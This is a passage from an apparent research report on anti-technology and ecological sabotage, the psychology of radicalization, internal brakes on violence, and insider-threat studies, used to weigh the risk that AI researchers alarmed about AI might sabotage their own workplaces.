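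In Germany the attacks have been on infrastructure. Left-wing militants around Berlin have used the name Vulkangruppe ("Volcano Group") since 2011. In March 2024 the group claimed a fire that cut the power to Tesla's car factory outside the city and halted production for about a week. In its statement, the group accused Tesla of exploiting workers, damaging the environment and helping to spread surveillance. In January 2026 it claimed another attack, which cut off power to more than 45,000 homes, 2,200 businesses and four hospitals in Berlin, affecting about 100,000 people. *Halbes Jahr nach Stromausfall in Berlin* (Koch-Klaucke, 2026) reported in July that federal police had checked hundreds of tips without a breakthrough.

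AI has begun to appear among the reasons for such attacks. HSToday connects an arson at a Berlin microchip factory in June 2025 with growing alarm about AI in insurrectionary anarchist publications. The Vulkangruppe's letter about the January blackout reportedly complained of AI's energy use, among much else. These militants seem to have recently added AI to a long list of objections to capitalism and industry, so saying that fear of AI caused the blackout would overstate its role.

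Later German cases are even harder to classify. In June 2026 someone set fire to a substation in Reutlingen and blacked out the town at night (Rhein-Zeitung, *Anschläge auf die Stromversorgung in Deutschland*, 2026). After an attack on the substation at the Jänschwalde power station, a letter surfaced that was supposedly from a man acting alone. RTL's *Bekennerschreiben nach Angriff auf Umspannwerk aufgetaucht* (2026) reported in September that police were checking whether it was genuine. In October a previously unknown group, Kinder des Zorns ("Children of Wrath"), claimed responsibility for a blackout in the Berlin district of Marzahn in a letter that *Stromnetzsabotage in Berlin* (Steinmüller, 2026) describes as critical of capitalism. Attacks on the same kind of target can have quite different motives, since a power station serves everyone, including any group an attacker wants to harm.

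### How many attacks, and how many deaths?

Published totals of incidents involving the environmental and animal-rights movements range from a few hundred to more than eleven thousand because researchers and officials have counted different things.

| Source | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Jarboe | Criminal acts by the ALF and ELF in the US, 1996 to early 2002 | Over 600 |
| FBI | Crimes by environmental and animal-rights extremists in the US, about 1990–2005 | 1,200 |
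| Chermak and colleagues | Arsons and bombings by the ALF and ELF in the US, 1995–2010 | 239 |
| Carson and colleagues | Crimes by environmental and animal-rights extremists in the US, 1970–2007 | 1,069 |
| Good Authority | Criminal actions by radical animal-rights activists worldwide, 2003–2010 | 5,578 |
| Loadenthal, cited by Fleming | Illegal incidents linked to both movements, 1973–2010 | 11,562 |

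The first figure is an FBI estimate from *Testimony of James F. Jarboe, Domestic Terrorism Section*, presented to Congress in 2002, which also estimated damage at more than $43 million. The larger total comes from the FBI's *When Talk Turns to Terror* (2005) and covers incidents ranging from spray-painted cars to firebombed apartment buildings. Counts that include graffiti make a movement look more active but less dangerous, because they combine rare serious attacks with many minor ones.

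Using the definition from the Global Terrorism Database, a standard academic record of attacks, Carson, LaFree and Dugan (2012), in *Terrorist and Non-Terrorist Criminal Attacks by Radical Environmental and Animal Rights Groups*, classed 17% of their 1,069 incidents as terrorism, or about 180. Sivan Hirsch-Hoefler and Cas Mudde, in Good Authority's *Ecoterrorism* (2014), put the share below 10% because they counted only acts that make people fear for their physical safety. That definition would exclude burning an empty truck at night but might include burning one outside its owner's bedroom. Hirsch-Hoefler and Mudde's worldwide total came largely from reports sent to a sympathetic magazine by activists, who have an incentive to report successes and leave out embarrassments.

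Most of the attacks in each of these counts were on property. Of the 1,069 American incidents, 933 were attacks on facilities and three were assassinations. The assassination category appears to follow the Global Terrorism Database, which defines it by the attacker's aim and includes failed attempts, so the figure does not mean that three people died. Fleming reports that four attacks in Loadenthal's much larger collection were fatal, about one in 2,900. Kaczynski committed three of them. The fourth was the 2002 murder of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn by an animal-rights activist who said he had acted to protect Muslims.

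If neither man killed for the environment, the environmental movement's record in that collection contains no killings. Fleming, however, warns against defining the movement to exclude anyone who kills. Men who called themselves eco-fascists, or whose manifestos mixed racism with environmental themes, murdered more than 80 people in Christchurch, El Paso and Buffalo between 2019 and 2022. They chose mosques and shops used by minorities, which suggests that race mattered much more to them than ecology. But they claimed to be defending nature, and may have been sincere.

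The large movements damaged property many times but avoided killing, while individuals with their own doctrines caused the deaths. Some of the restraint was deliberate. The ELF described itself as non-violent because its actions had physically harmed nobody, and activists whom Carson and colleagues interviewed seemed to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of breaking the law with some care. In *Threat Assessments and Radical Environmentalism*, Taylor (2003) also cautioned against lumping radical environmentalists, animal-rights groups and green anarchists together when predicting violence. Of the three, he thought only green anarchism could supply a possible rationale for weapons of mass death, and he doubted that its followers would use them.

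Luck also helped prevent deaths. In 1992 an animal-rights arson at Michigan State University forced two students working late to run from the building. A record of 239 arsons and bombings without a death is compatible with a risk of death as high as about 1 in 80 per attack, by the same method used earlier to interpret the record of zero sabotage cases. A group can sincerely intend to hurt nobody and still probably kill someone if it sets enough fires.

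### Three grievances and three milieus

Until recently, few scholars treated hostility to technology as a cause in its own right. Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath, does so in *A Silent Escalation* (2026), which describes anti-technology extremism as the belief that technology threatens people's material, ontological and existential security, and that the remedy is to eradicate it.

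The material grievance is about livelihoods: lost jobs, exploitation and widening inequality. The ontological grievance is about what it means to be human, including the feeling that machines are draining life of meaning or taking decisions away from people. The existential grievance is the fear that technology will destroy humanity, nature or civilisation. AI can provoke all three, which Lubrano gives as one reason it has become a focus of anti-technology anger. A person can have one grievance without the others. An illustrator whose clients have switched to image generators may be indifferent to existential risk, and a very well-paid researcher who fears extinction may have no material grievance.

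Lubrano finds the ideas mainly in three milieus, or loose circles of people who share publications and heroes. Insurrectionary anarchists want to attack the state and capitalism now, in small groups, without waiting for a mass movement. The Vulkangruppe broadly fits this description. Eco-extremists such as ITS see wild nature and civilisation as opposed and may regard human life as worthless. Eco-fascists combine the defence of nature with racial supremacy. The three milieus overlap, and Kaczynski has admirers in all of them, although he came to regret having called himself an anarchist and wrote an essay condemning eco-fascism. CLODO, a group that attacked computer companies in France in the early 1980s and claimed to consist of computer workers, is a rare case of people targeting their own industry.

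These circles share a picture of technology as a single "mega-machine" in which every part supports the rest, which makes almost anything a possible target. Lubrano sees two kinds of violence, one against infrastructure and the other against people who represent technology, including researchers. In April 2026, on the night of the shooting at the Indianapolis councillor's home, an anarchist cell allegedly sabotaged electrical equipment near Bourges in France and cut the power to arms factories. A few days earlier, police in Rome had detained a man accused of planning attacks inspired by Kaczynski.

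Lubrano sees these events as part of a quiet escalation over about fifteen years. He may be right, but he acknowledges that no comprehensive global database of anti-technology attacks exists and that earlier researchers often put such attacks in other categories. Without a consistent count, it is hard to tell whether attacks have increased or are just getting more attention, especially after the firebombing of Sam Altman's home.

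His framework describes the grievances of extremists, but most people with those grievances are not extremists. The Lowy Institute makes this point about Pause AI and Stop AI, which it regards as expressions of real public concern. An AI researcher who fears extinction shares the existential grievance with some violent people, but usually belongs to none of the three milieus and has spent a career building the kind of technology they want to destroy.

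### What the sabotage achieved

Sabotage cost its targets money but did not threaten whole industries. The FBI's figure of $43 million over about six years averages roughly $7 million a year across logging, construction, meat, fur and research. Individual victims suffered much more than this average suggests, since Chermak and colleagues judged the damage substantial or worse in over 42% of the 239 arsons and bombings. But the Vail resort rebuilt and completed the expansion the arsonists had wanted to stop. Tesla's factory restarted within about a week, and the local council approved a plan to enlarge it two months later.

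These examples cannot settle the matter, because deterrence is hard to observe. If a company quietly decided against building a new laboratory or fur farm, that decision would not appear in any figures. Open protest has had clearer successes. Taylor credits campaigns of mass civil disobedience, including long blockades of logging roads, with occasionally forcing significant concessions. But some of the same people were also sabotaging equipment, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

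The University of Washington arson shows how a secret attack can badly harm the wrong people. On 21 May 2001, an ELF cell set fire to the university's Center for Urban Horticulture in Seattle. Its members targeted the office of Toby Bradshaw, a plant geneticist they believed was genetically engineering poplar trees. Bradshaw denied this and said his poplars were conventionally bred hybrids. The fire spread well beyond his office and destroyed the work of colleagues, some of whom were trying to restore wetlands and conserve rare plants. LA Indymedia's *FBI* (2002) put the damage at $5.6 million. The university rebuilt the centre.

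The arsonists loved wild plants, yet they had burned down a place that helped to save them. Secrecy was surely part of the reason for this mistake. Anyone planning an open protest against Bradshaw would have had to publish the accusation, and he could have answered it. The arsonists could consult only one another. An employee sabotaging her own organisation would be less likely to pick the wrong office, but she too would be unable to test her reasoning on colleagues who might disagree, and she could be just as wrong about the consequences of the damage.

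Sabotage can also help or hurt people who pursue the same change lawfully, which sociologists call a radical flank effect. The sociologist Herbert Haines found in the 1980s that outside funding for moderate American civil-rights organisations had grown as more militant groups became prominent in the 1960s, apparently because donors wanted to strengthen the moderates. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg described movements with and without a radical faction to participants. Participants supported the moderate faction more when another faction used radical tactics such as property destruction, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison.

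Earlier experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, published in 2020, however, found that blocking roads or vandalising property made people identify less with the activists responsible and support their cause less. The two results could both hold if moderates gain support when the public sees them as a separate group and lose it when the public sees one movement. Neither set of experiments tested how people react to learning that an insider secretly corrupted a project, so any estimate of how insider sabotage would affect public support for AI safety is a guess.

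Opponents have good reason to blur the differences between the factions. When Kaczynski's manifesto appeared in 1995, the television host Tony Snow said it sounded like a book by Al Gore, then vice-president and a conventional environmentalist. Fleming traces much of Kaczynski's reputation as an environmental terrorist to commentators who wanted to discredit their political rivals. Kaczynski had explicitly distinguished himself from radical environmentalists, most of whom, he wrote, opposed violence against people, but people still blamed them for his bombs.

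## How does moral alarm lead a few people to sabotage, and most people not?

Most people who believe that an industry is doing terrible harm never break a law to stop it. There is little good evidence that people become violent once their opinions are extreme enough, but many of the early models that psychologists developed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 assume this. These models describe a sequence of stages. In Fathali Moghaddam's 2005 model, a person climbs a narrowing staircase from a sense of injustice to anger, then to a morality that justifies terrorism, and then into a terrorist group. An employer who relied on such a model would suspect many harmless people.

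### Radical opinion and radical action

McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, replace the staircase with two pyramids, one for opinion and one for action. The opinion pyramid has people who don't care about the cause at its base, then sympathisers, who believe in the cause but don't justify violence, then people who justify violence, and at the top people who feel a personal moral duty to use it. The action pyramid has people who do nothing at its base, then activists, who stay within the law, then radicals, who break it, and at the top terrorists, who attack civilians. People can skip levels, and they can be high on one pyramid and low on the other. An AI researcher who fears human extinction, rejects violence and signs an open letter is a sympathiser and an activist. If she secretly corrupted a training run, she would be a radical on the action pyramid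 even if her opinion of violence had not changed.

The case for separating radical belief from radical action rests partly on comparing how many people hold such beliefs with how many act on them. In opinion polls, at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. That would be about 50,000 adults in each country, but perhaps only hundreds were involved in jihadist violence. McCauley and Moskalenko conclude that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. This figure is rough and comes from one movement, and nobody appears to have made a similar estimate for people alarmed about AI.

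Action without radical opinions is also common. People join violent groups to help a friend, to gain status, for excitement or to escape their own problems, and some adopt the ideology only afterwards. Lawful activism also does not reliably lead to illegal or violent action. In *Measuring Political Mobilization*, Moskalenko and McCauley (2009) asked American and Ukrainian students, and a representative panel of Americans, how willing they were to take part in legal political action and in illegal or violent political action. The two kinds of willingness were correlated but distinct, and the results gave only mixed support to the popular idea of a "conveyor belt" from activism to radicalism.

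Opportunity may explain part of the gap between opinion and action. Humam al-Balawi praised jihad online for months but did nothing violent until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan as an agent. He then blew himself up at a CIA base in Afghanistan. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that means and opportunity may explain better than motive why so few radicals act. If so, the 99% figure might be too reassuring about insiders, because some employees already have access to what they might want to damage, whereas most people with radical opinions would have to find a weapon and a way in.

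### Closed channels

One proposed reason people move from opinion to illegal action is that they believe lawful ways to change a decision have failed or will work too late. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, first sought negotiation, regulation and protection. According to the Lowy Institute, some turned to machine-breaking only after these efforts had repeatedly failed. In an experiment published in 1990, Stephen Wright and colleagues put participants in a disadvantaged group and varied their chances of joining an advantaged one. Participants tended to choose rule-breaking protest when they had no chance of joining.

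The most detailed evidence comes from three surveys in *Explaining Radical Group Behaviour* (Tausch, Becker and colleagues, 2011). In the first, conducted during protests against tuition fees, 332 German students rated how likely they were to take part in actions ranging from signing a legal complaint to setting fire to university buildings. All of these actions had already occurred in the protests. In the second, 157 Muslim students in India answered questions about discrimination against Muslims and their sympathy for Muslim groups that used violence. In the third, 466 British Muslims recruited through Facebook answered questions about British foreign policy, their willingness to protest lawfully, and their attitudes to violence against soldiers and civilians.

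All three surveys measured anger, contempt and efficacy. In the first two, efficacy meant the belief that one's group could improve its situation. In the third, it meant trust in the government and a belief that voting matters. The table shows the change in each outcome associated with a one-point rise in each measure, holding the other measures constant. "Unclear" marks results that were not statistically significant. The outcomes used different scales, so the numbers can be compared only within a row.

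| Outcome | Anger | Contempt | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| German students: lawful protest | 0.38 | −0.04 (unclear) | 0.36 |
| German students: blocking roads and buildings, disrupting events | 0.23 | 0.11 (unclear) | 0.12 (unclear) |
| German students: arson, stone-throwing, attacks on people | 0.00 (unclear) | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Indian Muslims: support for violence | −0.09 (unclear) | 0.26 | −0.16 (unclear) |
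| British Muslims: lawful protest | 0.46 | −0.01 (unclear) | 0.16 (borderline) |
| British Muslims: support for violence against soldiers | 0.12 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| British Muslims: support for violence against civilians | 0.01 (unclear) | 0.02 | −0.01 (unclear) |

People who thought their group could succeed were more willing to protest lawfully. The evidence is weaker for the theory's other claim, that hopelessness goes with violence. Belief in the group's success had a clear negative relation with violence in only two of the four tests: among the German students and, for attacks on soldiers, among the British Muslims. The German relation was also tiny, partly because almost every student gave the violent actions the lowest possible rating, which left little variation to explain.

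Tausch and colleagues found that students grouped arson with attacks on the police, while blocking a building formed a separate category. Students with a stronger sense of efficacy seemed, if anything, more willing to block buildings. It is hard to say where sabotage fits, because the survey included nothing like quietly damaging a computer system, which injures nobody directly but requires deceiving colleagues for weeks.

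All three surveys questioned people only once, so they cannot establish whether losing faith in lawful protest came before or after support for violence. A student already drawn to violence might have decided that lawful protest was hopeless because that belief made violence easier to defend. The surveys also measured intentions and sympathies, not actions. If 99% of people with radical opinions never act, a survey of opinions will miss much of what distinguishes the few who do.

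### Anger, contempt and conviction

Anger and contempt often occur together, but psychologists think they have different purposes. An angry person usually wants the other person to behave better and still hopes for a tolerable relationship with them. A contemptuous person has given up on the other person, often after anger failed to change them. Tausch and colleagues therefore expected anger to go with lawful protest and contempt with violence.

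As Tausch and colleagues expected, contempt had a clear positive relation to violence in all four tests and none to lawful protest. The results for anger were less consistent. Among British Muslims, anger about foreign policy was associated with more support for attacks on soldiers, with a coefficient twice as large as that for contempt. They suggest that respondents may have regarded attacks on soldiers as legitimate in a war. That is plausible, but an employee could make a similar exception for herself by deciding that damaging a dangerous machine isn't really violence. The Indian and British surveys also measured contempt crudely, with a single question each.

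These surveys' closest measure of moral conviction is how unjust people thought the policy was. Among the German students, a stronger sense of injustice was linked mainly to lawful protest, with a small indirect link to violence through contempt. On this evidence, conviction makes people more politically active, and other things determine whether they stay within the law.

Moral alarm may be enough on its own to lead a few people to radical action. McCauley and Moskalenko describe a rare type of lone attacker, the "caring-compelled", who is socially connected and mentally healthy but feels unusually strong sympathy for victims. Their example is Clayton Waagner, who twice shut down abortion clinics across the United States with anthrax threats. He turned to radical action after holding his stillborn granddaughter and thinking of aborted foetuses. They admit that people like him are a problem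 for their model, because an opinion and a strong emotion seem to have been enough in his case. They place Theodore Kaczynski in a different type of lone attacker, who has few social ties, a grievance and mental health problems.

### Significance, friends and shocks

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski has proposed that many of the motives for terrorism stem from a single need, the quest for significance, which he describes as "the fundamental desire to matter, to be someone, to have respect". Humiliation or failure can awaken this need. An ideology then presents violence as a way to matter, and a social circle approves. The idea fits many biographies, but it may be too broad. McCauley and Moskalenko object that it reduces revenge, grievance and devotion to a leader to special cases of one need, and that a security officer would find that need harder to detect than an ordinary grievance. Wanting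 to matter is also one of the most common reasons people choose ambitious work of any kind, including work on AI safety.

The evidence on small groups is more concrete. Marc Sageman studied 172 participants in jihad against the West and found that family and friendship ties were central to how they became involved. Some developed radical beliefs only after joining. Donatella della Porta studied underground groups in Italy, Germany and Spain, as well as jihadists, and found that political commitment and friendship strengthened each other. Once such groups went into hiding and lost touch with sympathisers, they became more extreme and cared more about protecting and avenging their members than about the original cause. In the American arson figures, personal ties were also a common route to involvement.

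Breaking the rules may increase a person's isolation. *Committed dissidents* (2011) reports an experiment in which 175 participants imagined taking part in different kinds of protest. Those who imagined radical action identified less with the wider group they were acting for, but only if that group's norms were against such action. This seemed to be partly because the wider group now looked uncommitted. A small violation could therefore weaken the influence of the moderates who might have prevented the next one, although real protest may affect people differently from imagined protest.

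Researchers also give weight to sudden losses. The death of a relative, a divorce, a dismissal or a move away from home can cut the ties that keep a person's views stable, which psychologists call unfreezing. McCauley and Moskalenko think unfreezing strengthens other causes but is not a cause on its own. Confrontation can have a more direct effect, as it did when Lee Dessaux attacked the bison hunters. Secret sabotage, unlike an outburst such as his, requires patience, so a shock is more likely to contribute to it by changing what a person thinks than by making her lose control.

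### A campaign that nearly won

Few researchers have been able to follow real activists as their prospects changed. *The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign* (Ellefsen and Busher, 2020) does so for a British campaign known as SHAC. The campaign began in 1999 to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, then the world's largest contract animal-testing company. SHAC's open wing organised demonstrations and published information about targets, while an underground wing damaged property and threatened people. Ellefsen and Busher interviewed 20 organisers, most of whom had been to prison, observed seven weeks of criminal trials and read the campaign's publications.

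The early years support the theory of closed channels. Activists persuaded one investor after another to abandon the company, and it nearly went bankrupt in 2001. Organisers remembered believing that they were about to win, and more serious violence seemed unnecessary. Even the underground wing became less militant than animal liberation activists had been in the 1980s and 1990s. Then the government stepped in to save the company, and a court jailed the campaign's three founders for six months. As one activist recalled the reasoning, if shouting "Evil!" outside a laboratory could get people arrested, they might as well do something more militant. In the first three months of 2004, 32 company directors received threatening visits at home, compared with 10 in the whole of 2003.

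Some of the campaign's timing does not fit the idea that hopelessness leads to violence. Its most notorious assault took place in February 2001, when someone hit the company's managing director over the head with a pick-axe handle. At that time the company was still close to collapse and the campaign's founders were still free. When the campaign was failing, after mass arrests in 2007, its British activists mostly did not become more violent. Some wanted to go entirely underground, but the movement shifted towards winning public support and promoting veganism. In mainland Europe, however, arson and explosive attacks increased in 2009. Hopelessness therefore seems to have pushed some people towards militancy and others out of it, though exhaustion and fear of prison surely contributed to the retreat.

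Ellefsen and Busher acknowledge that they did not ask directly about restraint and that most of their interviewees came from the open wing. They could not count the people who had considered violence and decided against it. The interviews took place in 2013 and 2014, so the activists already knew how the campaign had turned out when they recalled the optimism of 1999.

### What holds activists back

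SHAC's activists often had the opportunity to hurt people but rarely did, and they never killed anyone. Internal brakes, the norms and arguments that a movement's own members use to hold back escalation, explain much of this restraint. *The internal brakes on violent escalation* (Busher, Holbrook and Macklin, 2019) contains the standard typology. The three researchers studied British and international jihadists, the British extreme right in the 1990s, and the British animal liberation movement from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s. In each case they looked for moments when members warned against escalation, tried to stop it or punished it afterwards. For animal liberation they used memoirs, movement magazines, press reports and earlier research, and interviewed two former activists and an academic expert.

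They sorted the brakes they found into five types. The strategic brake is the judgement that violence would not work or would do their cause more harm than good. Animal activists often told one another that an action wasn't "worth it", because people in prison could not help animals. The moral brake is the belief that some acts or targets are wrong. The Animal Liberation Front's guidelines told members to take precautions against harming any animal, humans included, and arsonists often set timers for hours when buildings should have been empty. The same morality could also justify destruction, since some activists thought the duty to save animals from imminent death outweighed the law.

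The third brake is self-image. Activists who saw themselves as non-violent, and compared themselves with Gandhi and Martin Luther King, had a reason to refuse violence even if it might have worked. The fourth is a refusal to treat everyone on the other side as an enemy, which leaves room to persuade some of them. The last is organisational, and depends on how a group spends its effort and where its members can argue. Some of the more radical activists founded a magazine, *Arkangel*, to unite the movement, and moderates then used it to criticise violent tactics.

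The mixture differed between movements. Strategic arguments were more prominent than moral ones on the extreme right, while jihadists mostly worried about losing public support and about what their religion permitted. Busher and colleagues found many more appeals to self-image in the animal liberation movement than in the other two. Members could also impose penalties. After an arson attack on a pub endangered bystanders, the Animal Liberation Front's supporters' group withheld the money it usually gave to activists facing trial, and nobody carried out a similar attack afterwards. Only the movement could have imposed this penalty, though one case cannot prove that it worked.

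Brakes can also change how people respond to a shock. In 1991 a young hunt saboteur, Mike Hill, died after falling from a vehicle driven by a hunt supporter. A vigil outside the driver's house became a raid on it. When another young saboteur, Tom Worby, was killed two years later, many activists again wanted revenge, but local saboteurs asked for calm because they would face the retaliation. The longer version of the study, published by CREST, a British research centre on security threats, quotes a memoir by the activist Keith Mann on both deaths. Mann recalls that marchers stopped chanting that they would die for the cause after people had done so.

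The brakes sometimes failed. Activists sent letter bombs to the leaders of the main British parties in 1982. Shrapnel from a car bomb reportedly injured a passing baby around 1990, and a group calling itself the Justice Department claimed about 100 attacks in 1994. According to CREST, people acting largely alone carried out some of the most violent campaigns, and the absence of deaths was partly luck. Most of the brakes work only if other people know or suspect what someone intends to do. An employee who told nobody about her plan would not face arguments from friends or the threat of losing their support, so only her conscience and her idea of what kind of person she is could restrain her.

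The typology describes brakes but does not measure how well they work. Frequent appeals for restraint may come from a peaceful movement, or from one whose members are close to violence and arguing about it. Public appeals may also be meant for journalists and the police. *How the "Internal Brakes" on Violent Escalation Work and Fail* (Busher, Holbrook and Macklin, 2023) later proposed a framework that relates brakes to individual decisions and to the wider conflict.

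### The people nobody studied

In most research on how people turn to violence, researchers read the histories of known attackers and look for what they had in common. This method can make almost any widespread experience look like a cause.

Suppose that 10,000 people are alarmed about a technology and 10 of them commit sabotage. A researcher studies the 10 and finds that 8 had lost faith in lawful channels. Whether this sets them apart depends on how many of the other 9,990, whom the researcher has not studied, had also lost faith. The table shows two possibilities.

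| Share of the other 9,990 who had also lost faith | Risk of sabotage among people who had lost faith | Risk among people who had not |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 in 8,000, or 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 2,000, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 20% | 8 in 2,006, or about 1 in 250 | 2 in 7,994, or about 1 in 4,000 |

Losing faith makes no difference to the risk of sabotage in the first row, but is associated with a sixteenfold increase in the second. A researcher who studied only the saboteurs would have identical data in both cases. Even in the second row, 1,998 of the 2,006 people who had lost faith committed no sabotage, so a company that treated them all as dangerous would be wrong about more than 99% of them.

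To learn why a few people act, researchers can compare them with people who held similar views and did not. McCauley and Moskalenko regard such comparisons as valuable and rare. In one they describe, from 2010, Jamie Bartlett, Jonathan Birdwell and Michael King compared 58 al-Qaeda-inspired terrorists convicted in Europe and Canada with 28 non-violent Muslim radicals from the same countries. Both groups distrusted the government, hated its foreign policy and felt excluded to some degree, and many people in both had gone through an identity crisis. Researchers who studied only the terrorists might have taken any of these for a cause.

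The terrorists, however, loathed Western society and had a shallower understanding of Islam than the non-violent radicals. Peer pressure and a code of honour that rewarded violence were often part of their path. The non-violent radicals were more likely to have a job, to have been to university and to have taken part in political protest. On this evidence, a manager would be wrong to treat protest as a warning sign, but the comparison has flaws. The profiles of the terrorists came from court records and news reports, while Bartlett and colleagues interviewed 20 of the radicals in depth. People who agree to a long interview may also be unusually sociable.

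Studies of activists, including the American arson figures, have the same problem. Most of the SHAC activists interviewed had been to prison, but the campaign's mailing list reportedly had 10,000 members, most of whom probably never broke a law. No comparable study of AI researchers is possible, because there are no confirmed saboteurs to compare with their colleagues.

### Does apocalyptic language cause violence?

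After the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, some commentators blamed the way people talk about AI. Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, makes the case most directly in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026). She argues that people who expect a catastrophe tolerate more risk and become readier to support or commit extreme acts. Ordinary moral rules may no longer seem to apply if the world is about to end. She points to Islamic State, which used prophecies of the last days to justify brutality and create urgency, and to Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of the firebombing. She also notes that much of the frightening language comes from the heads of AI companies.

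Such a belief could supply a motive, because almost any act that stops a project can look justified to someone who is certain the project will kill everybody. But expecting the apocalypse is evidently a very poor predictor of violence. Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That would be roughly 100 million adults, almost none of whom have attacked anyone over it.

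But the poll does not prove that such language is harmless. If a message reached 100 million people and raised each person's yearly chance of attacking someone by 1 in 50 million, it would cause two extra attacks a year. No survey could detect a change that small. So both sides can be right, because a message can leave nearly everyone peaceful and still contribute to a few attacks. Abrams's examples cannot show whether that happens, because they include only people and groups who turned to violence. Apocalyptic language might also affect whom a violent person attacks more than whether he attacks, as Fleming thought ideology had done for Kaczynski.

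A more basic objection is that the warning may be true. If advanced AI does carry a serious risk of human extinction, people need to know, and the possibility that one listener in many millions will react violently is a weak reason to withhold the warning from everyone else. Abrams accepts that AI leaders must be open about the risks, and asks them to rely on facts rather than fear. This is good advice for people making exaggerated claims, but it is less helpful to a researcher whose honest estimate is frightening, because she cannot soften it without misleading people.

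Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, of the Royal Military College of Canada, instead blames "AI evangelism", in which executives describe enormous disruption as inevitable. At a university event in Washington covered by The National, he said he thinks this can make vulnerable people desperate. His complaint applies to cheerful predictions as much as to gloomy ones. It fits the research on closed channels better than a general warning about doom does, because people have a reason to campaign against a grave danger only if they hear that it can be prevented. Nobody appears to have tested whether describing a danger as preventable or inevitable affects violence.

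Veilleux-Lepage and Mauro Lubrano, speaking at the same event, both warned against equating calls for AI regulation with extremism. McCauley (2020) goes further in *The ABC Model*, suggesting that radical action may be easier to reduce if we give up on changing radical opinions. In *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2026) recommend promoting non-violent activism and paying more attention to what people believe the public thinks of violence, because that belief can encourage or discourage violence. On this view, a prominent critic of AI could do some good by condemning the firebombing, and she would not have to soften her estimate of AI's danger to do so.

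## What is known about insiders who acted against their own workplace?

Environmental saboteurs mostly attacked places where they had never worked. Employees have access, but they also have colleagues, a salary and a manager who might listen to them, and any of these could change what they do. Studies of people who harmed their own employers provide some of the missing evidence about insiders, although few of those people acted for a cause.

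### Grudges and computer sabotage

*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents in which current or former staff used their knowledge of an organisation's computers to damage the organisation or harm someone in it. The incidents took place between 1996 and 2002 in American critical infrastructure, mostly in information and telecommunications companies. The researchers, who came from the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security group at Carnegie Mellon University, found the cases in news reports, court databases and Secret Service files. They left out anyone whose main aim was money or theft, and traced each case back from the damage to when the person first had the idea.

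Most of these insiders were angry with their employers. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of the incidents, and 85% of the insiders had a grievance beforehand, nearly always about work. In 92% of cases, an event or series of events, most often a dismissal, triggered the insider's actions. One city employee, passed over for promotion to finance director, destroyed files the day before the new director started.

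Keeney and colleagues do not list ideology among the insiders' motives. But 12% of the insiders were unhappy with company policies and 12% with company culture, and either complaint could include a moral objection. Even if none of the 49 insiders acted for a cause, ideology could still account for up to about 6% of such sabotage, based on the method used earlier to interpret a record of zero cases.

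The typical saboteur in this study also differs from a worried AI researcher in employment status and access. About 59% of the saboteurs had already left the organisation, and only 43% still had authorised access. Most of the attacks were noticed because a system behaved oddly or stopped working. Someone who wants revenge usually wants the employer to feel the damage, which makes it easy to find, whereas an employee who wanted to hold back a project would prefer colleagues to blame bad luck. The study could include only sabotage that somebody noticed, so it may overstate how much sabotage is vengeful. Keeney and colleagues acknowledge that the known cases may not be representative.

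Fear of punishment seems to have done little to deter these people. About 85% had not considered how severe the consequences might be, although 90% ended up facing criminal charges. This is a problem for estimates of insider risk that rely on legal deterrence, as Banerjee and Aarne's partly does. A researcher who spent months deciding what to do would presumably think harder about prison than someone who acted on the day he lost his job, but she might still decide that sabotage was worth going to prison for.

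A much larger American collection of cases also links sabotage to resentment. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) covers roughly 1,100 insiders, mainly from federal criminal cases of fraud, theft of intellectual property, misuse and sabotage. Only 51 showed signs of being disgruntled, and 34 of those had committed computer sabotage. Court records do not always describe how insiders felt about their employers, so the true number of disgruntled insiders is probably higher.

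### Ideology and disclosure

Ideology is much more prominent in British data. In 2013 the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), then the government's authority on personnel security, published a study of insider cases. According to Data Centre Solutions, it covered 120 British cases from a range of industries. Digitalisation World reports that money was the main motive in 47% of them and ideology in 20%. Desire for recognition accounted for 14%, loyalty to friends, family or country for another 14%, and revenge for only 6%.

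Revenge was far more common in the American study because that study covered acts of sabotage and excluded crimes committed for money. The British study included every kind of insider act, of which only 3% were physical sabotage and 2% electronic sabotage. About 47% were unauthorised disclosures of sensitive information, and 42% were what CPNI calls process corruption, in which an employee alters an internal procedure for his own ends. Another 6% involved giving an outsider access to the organisation's assets.

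By these percentages, about 24 of the 120 insiders acted for ideological reasons and six committed sabotage. If motive and type of act were unrelated, roughly one would have done both. The real number may have been zero, because CPNI found that ideology was closely linked to disclosure, and insiders who acted for a cause mostly gave information to others.

Sabotage makes up a different share of cases in other collections, depending on what the researchers were looking for. The wider Secret Service and CERT project gathered 150 cases, according to CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats*, so the 49 sabotage cases were about a third of the total. That project collected only computer crimes, so it left out employees who leaked documents or falsified expenses without attacking a computer. In a business survey by the accounting firm PwC, which CPNI cited in 2013,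 6% of respondents reported at least one case of sabotage of systems or data. Among large organisations, 49% reported losing or leaking confidential information, though many of those losses must have been accidents.

American research on insiders in defence and intelligence is mostly about secrets. The Defense Department's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, has studied 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences since 1947. It sorts their acts into five types, which include leaking but not sabotage. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) examines people who removed defence resources without permission. An official who secretly ruined a weapons programme for moral reasons would not fit neatly into either study, so such people are scarce in the data partly because of how researchers have defined their subject.

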